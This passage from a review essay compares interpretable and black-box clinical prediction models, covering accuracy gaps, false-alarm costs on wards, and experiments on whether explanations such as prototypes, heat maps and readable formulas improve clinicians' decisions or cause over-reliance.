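Larger models do not always predict more accurately than simpler ones. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) describes a model with eight billion parameters that beat the count-based models on four of six diagnosis tasks. For pancreatic cancer, however, it scored 0.82, while a random forest scored 0.885.

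None of these studies isolates the value of a long history. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues found that the five most influential features for each outcome they examined came from the past year. In the New York tests, a model that could process 2,048 items ranked above two that could process 8,192. The top-ranked model could also process 8,192, but it was pretrained differently, to predict the time until each of about 8,000 codes appeared. How a model handles time may therefore matter more than how far back its input extends, though the models differed in too many ways to be sure.

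The value of free text is even less clear, because these comparisons contain no doctors' notes. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues used a language model to summarise coded records in words, then trained a second model on the summaries. This method performed best on the three tasks where the counts did not. Both language models were fairly small and dated from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

In *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of their model's improvement over QRISK3, the standard British risk score, to clinical text. But a program wrote that text from coded data, such as the patient's smoking status, and one sentence states the patient's QRISK risk group. The black-box model therefore receives information from the interpretable score it is meant to outperform, and the result is not evidence about real clinical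 notes.

A hospital that buys a pretrained model may also lose the benefit of pretraining. Jeanselme and colleagues tested a model pretrained at Stanford on New York patients. Even with the final regression fitted locally, it did worse than both the simple baseline and the same type of model pretrained in New York. The best pretrained models had their largest ranking advantage when labels were few, but their calibration was then worse than the baseline's.

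### Prototype networks and recurrent trees are mostly missing

None of the comparisons in this section includes a prototype sequence network or a recurrent decision tree. Among the medical prototype models, the one by Cai and colleagues predicted death about as well as a black box. The POETREE and ReMeDe papers report no tests of their trees on outcomes such as death.

The results for treatment decisions don't show how much accuracy these designs would lose when predicting outcomes, because the previous treatment explained so much of those scores. A recurrent tree might do relatively better on an outcome such as death, which has only two possible answers, because having few leaves would limit it less than it did with 25 dose combinations. But the tree also trailed on the yes-or-no decision about scans. Researchers could use MIMIC-IV to test both designs on deaths in intensive care without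 collecting new data.

### What a gap means on a ward

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards will deteriorate, and two models each catch 40 of them. The black-box model has a specificity of 90%, so it produces 95 false alarms among the 950 patients who won't deteriorate. An interpretable model with a specificity of 88% produces 114. Staff using the interpretable model have to check 19 more patients without finding any more who will deteriorate, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 30% to 26%.

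If risk scores follow one bell curve for patients who deteriorate and another of equal width for those who do not, these two models have AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.923. Many papers would call models that differ by 0.01 comparable, but that difference can mean a fifth more false alarms.

On the same assumptions, the Spanish recurrent network's AUROC of 0.879 would mean about 200 false alarms, and the decision tree's 0.797 would mean about 350. Few wards would accept about 150 more false alarms in exchange for a tree they could read. In the Dutch hospital, the LSTM's 0.757 would mean about 420 false alarms and PatWay-Net's 0.734 about 460. Either model would flag almost half of the patients who would not deteriorate, and that matters more than the choice between them.

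Real risk scores do not follow perfect bell curves, so a hospital should use its own records to count the alarms at its planned threshold, and measure how long each one takes to check. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a patient, 19 extra false alarms take just over three hours. A readable model could save some of that time if its reasons helped the nurse dismiss false alarms sooner, but patients would die if those reasons led the nurse to dismiss real alarms.

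## Whether readable reasoning improves clinicians' decisions

Advocates of readable models assume that clinicians who can see a model's reasoning will catch more errors and make better decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly with images or written cases rather than with patients on a ward.

### Four outcomes that papers often merge

An explanation can please clinicians, increase their trust in the model, help them trust it only when it is right, or improve their decisions. It can also do one of these while making another worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients. Doctor A follows it for 76 of those 80 and for 16 of the 20 patients for whom it is wrong. Doctor B follows it for 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. Doctor A follows the model more often (92 times against 78) but is right for fewer patients (80 against 86), so an explanation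 that made B behave like A would increase trust but harm patients.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) call B's pattern "appropriate trust" in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They found 45 studies of AI advice that included at least 30 clinicians. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Of the thirteen that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

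The results for trust were just as mixed, with four studies reporting an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases were desirable, because the explanation accompanied wrong advice and made clinicians more suspicious of it. Surveys in which doctors say they want explanations concern only the first of the four outcomes.

### EEG readers with and without a prototype network

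*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment on clinicians using a prototype network. Their network sorts EEGs from intensive care patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. Its 45 prototypes are all real recordings, and 15 of them represent cases between two categories.

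The prototype network had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black-box network that supplied its encoder's starting weights. This lead is uncertain because the 35,740 test samples come from only 761 patients, and when the researchers resampled whole patients, the prototype network scored higher in only 77% of the resamples. It also uses 50 seconds of EEG at a time, whereas the black box was designed for 10. The prototypes evidently did little harm to accuracy, but the comparison is weak evidence that they improved it.

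Eight people classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once without help and once with the network's probability for each category and one similar prototype on screen. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG specialists. Average accuracy, meaning agreement with the majority of expert labellers, was 47% without help and 71% with it. Every reader did better with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Practice cannot explain most of the gain, because the three readers who had help in the first round still scored an average of 20 points higher with it.

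The whole system helped these readers, but the experiment cannot show whether the prototypes contributed, because no group received the probabilities alone. A reader who ignored the prototype and always chose the most probable category would have done exactly as well as the network. Two comments from the survey afterwards suggest that readers may have relied more on the probabilities than on the prototypes. One reader found the probabilities useful, and another thought the system was worst at finding comparable EEGs.

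*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment that separated the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. The 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the small increase with the heat map could be due to chance. The heat map was a post-hoc explanation, so prototypes might do better, but showing that would require a similar comparison of clinicians working alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction and prototypes.

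Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed. Readers may therefore have seen wrong advice less often than they would in intensive care, so the study is not a good test of whether prototypes help people reject such advice.

### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses, including when the model is deliberately biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random,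 also saw explanations of the models' predictions.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or removed.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases, in which the model predicted a high risk of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps gave a clue to this bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age, but they did not restore clinicians' accuracy.

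The heat maps may have helped a little with the biased model, where their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians doing worse than they did without the model.

The trial tested post-hoc explanations, so it is not direct evidence about models that are interpretable by design. A clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that bone density was a proxy for age, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A points score with the same bias would list "aged 80 or over" and its points. The bias would be much easier to spot there, but the trial did not test whether clinicians would then discount the prediction.

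### When people could read the whole formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a fully readable model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, though not with clinicians. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants could see these weights, while others saw the same predictions from a model presented as a black box. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

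Participants who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what price the model would give, an ability Lipton calls simulatability. Yet they followed the model's good predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-fact black box. On ordinary apartments, seeing a model of any kind made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its prediction.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

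In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage disappeared for participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

A lung specialist knows more about asthma than most online workers know about property prices, so might be more likely to notice a wrong weight in a medical model. But specialists are busier, and a screen full of contributions could likewise distract them from the patient. Both remedies from these experiments would be easy to try on a ward. Staff could record their own estimate first, and the program could flag patients who are unlike those in its training data.

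### AICare and patient histories

Most of these experiments used a single image or a short description. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied AICare, a system for long patient histories. It predicts death within a year for people on dialysis and premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The screen shows changes in the patient's risk from visit to visit, the importance of each measurement, and a summary written by a language model.

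AICare uses a recurrent network with attention rather than a prototype network or a decision tree, so a doctor can read the importance scores but not the calculation that produced them. The language model writes its summary afterwards.

Sixteen clinicians assessed ten past cases each, five with AICare and five with a plain table of the same records. Their average workload score was 41.6 out of 100 with AICare and 47.5 with the table. Their confidence was 3.7 out of 5 with AICare and 3.3 with the table. They rated their trust in AICare at 5.2 out of 7.

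The effect on accuracy is much less certain, because the researchers measured it in only eight kidney clinicians at one hospital. The clinicians were right 72.5% of the time with AICare (29 of 40 answers) and 62.5% without it (25 of 40). The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80% with AICare, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%, a difference of two answers out of 15. None of these changes was statistically significant. The model was right on eight of the ten cases.

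In screen recordings, senior clinicians did more checking than juniors. They inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often and moved more between past trends and current values. One chief physician noticed that the written summary had listed digestive disease as a risk when the record showed none. Zhu, Sui and colleagues warn that juniors may accept the system's conclusions too readily. The recordings fit this warning, but three juniors are too few to establish it.

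As in the EEG study, nobody received the prediction without the explanation. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but their accuracy figures combine these with the cases it got right. The results therefore don't show whether clinicians trusted AICare more when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Similar cases, highlighted features and rules

An experiment published in 2024 by the Radiological Society of North America comes closest to directly comparing explanation by resemblance with explanation by features. In it, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison, much as a prototype network would provide.

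| | Boxes around features | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent considering the advice | less | more |

The similar case was less helpful when the advice was right, and it did not clearly protect physicians from wrong advice. Physicians accepted advice with boxes faster whether or not it was right. They did not rate either kind of explanation as clearly more useful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the effect on their decisions.

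Radiologists had chosen the comparison images by hand, so the experiment tested the idea of prototypes rather than a trained network. No group received advice without an explanation, so the results can show which of the two explanations worked better, but not whether either is better than none.

Other experiments included no wrong advice or tested a different kind of explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested several explanation techniques with a mock-up algorithm whose advice was always correct, so the study could not measure over-reliance.

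*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with no help and by 7.2% compared with a bare diagnosis. Accuracy was lower with a list of alternative diagnoses than with the reasoning. The reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, but it can still help by pointing out facts about the patient that a radiologist can check.

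There is less evidence on rules. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes the design of a tool for adjusting ventilators, during which physicians unanimously rejected a display of simple rules. They feared it would give "false security" because the rules only approximated the model. The same objection applies to POETREE's simplified flow chart when the original tree makes the predictions, but not to a tree that makes the predictions itself.

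### Over-reliance and the cost in time

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when one's own judgement or a quick check would have given a better answer. An explanation can encourage over-reliance simply by sounding competent. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

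*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations led users to agree with wrong advice in a medical imaging task. A prototype network could mislead clinicians in the same way. It might match a new patient to a past patient whose record is accurate and similar in every visible way, even though the two have different diseases.

To find out whether clinicians use the content of an explanation or are merely reassured by its presence, researchers can give them a fake one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the list of reasons for a recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors, so that each patient feature was shown with the wrong contribution. If shuffled reasons increase doctors' confidence as much as real ones, the increase does not come from the content.

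Checking an explanation properly takes time. The EEG readers needed 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without, although the times without help varied widely. Senior clinicians averaged 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it. The three juniors with usable recordings were faster with AICare, taking 75 seconds instead of 111, but this may not be a benefit because they also checked less.

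On the earlier hypothetical ward, the interpretable model produced 154 alarms, 114 of them false, and each patient took ten minutes to check. Reading the reasons for one minute per alarm would add more than two and a half hours. The interpretable model also produced 19 more false alarms than the black box. To make up for the time added by the reading and the extra false alarms, nurses would have to use the reasons to safely skip about 34 of the 114 unnecessary checks.

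### Which design has evidence on which outcome

| | Liking it | Trusting it | Trusting it only when it is right | Deciding better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | All seven EEG readers surveyed would recommend it | Not measured | Not tested | 47% to 71%, but perhaps because of the predictions |
| Recurrent decision tree | Five clinicians rated it easy to understand | Not measured | Not tested | Not tested |
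| Readable formula (laypeople) | Not measured | Followed no more closely than a black box | Worse in three of four experiments | No better than a black box |
| Heat maps | Varies | Varies | Little or no protection from a biased model | Small or no gain over the prediction alone |
| AICare | Usefulness rated 80 out of 100 | 5.2 out of 7 | Not reported | 62.5% to 72.5%, possibly by chance |

Neither of the two designs for patient histories has been tested to see whether clinicians who can see the reasoning reject more of the model's wrong predictions, which is the most important question for safety. The online workers who evaluated ProSeNet matched restaurant reviews to its prototypes by resemblance, but made no decisions with the model's help. An experiment with the MIMIC records could show clinicians a mix of correct and wrong predictions, each presented alone, with its real prototypes or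 tree path, or with a shuffled explanation.

### Readers who check a model before anyone uses it

Supporters of readable models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong readers. A doctor with two minutes per patient may miss a bad weight, but a developer or auditor can spend a week looking for it and has to find it only once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point about their own work. They knew a three-bathroom apartment would fool the model because they could read the $350,000 weight, and finding such a case would have been harder with a black box.

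The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in the same way, before any hospital had used it on patients. MEDIC's prototypes show that the model uses the number of days since registration, which a doctor could not know in advance. Neither benefit depended on a clinician reading the model's reasoning at the bedside.

An auditor can find more problems in a model when more of it is readable. An auditor can check every line of a points score. In a prototype network, an auditor can review all 45 stored EEGs and still miss a shortcut in the encoder. In a recurrent tree, an auditor can read the tree's questions, but the numbers that summarize the patient's history are unlabeled.

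Auditors can also explain away what they find, as the sepsis specialist may have done when a tree predicted a high risk of death for healthy-looking patients. The examples of success come from researchers who happened to notice an error, and nobody knows how many other errors they missed. A fair test would plant known errors in readable and black-box models, give auditors the same time and the usual post-hoc tools, and count how many errors they found in each type of model.
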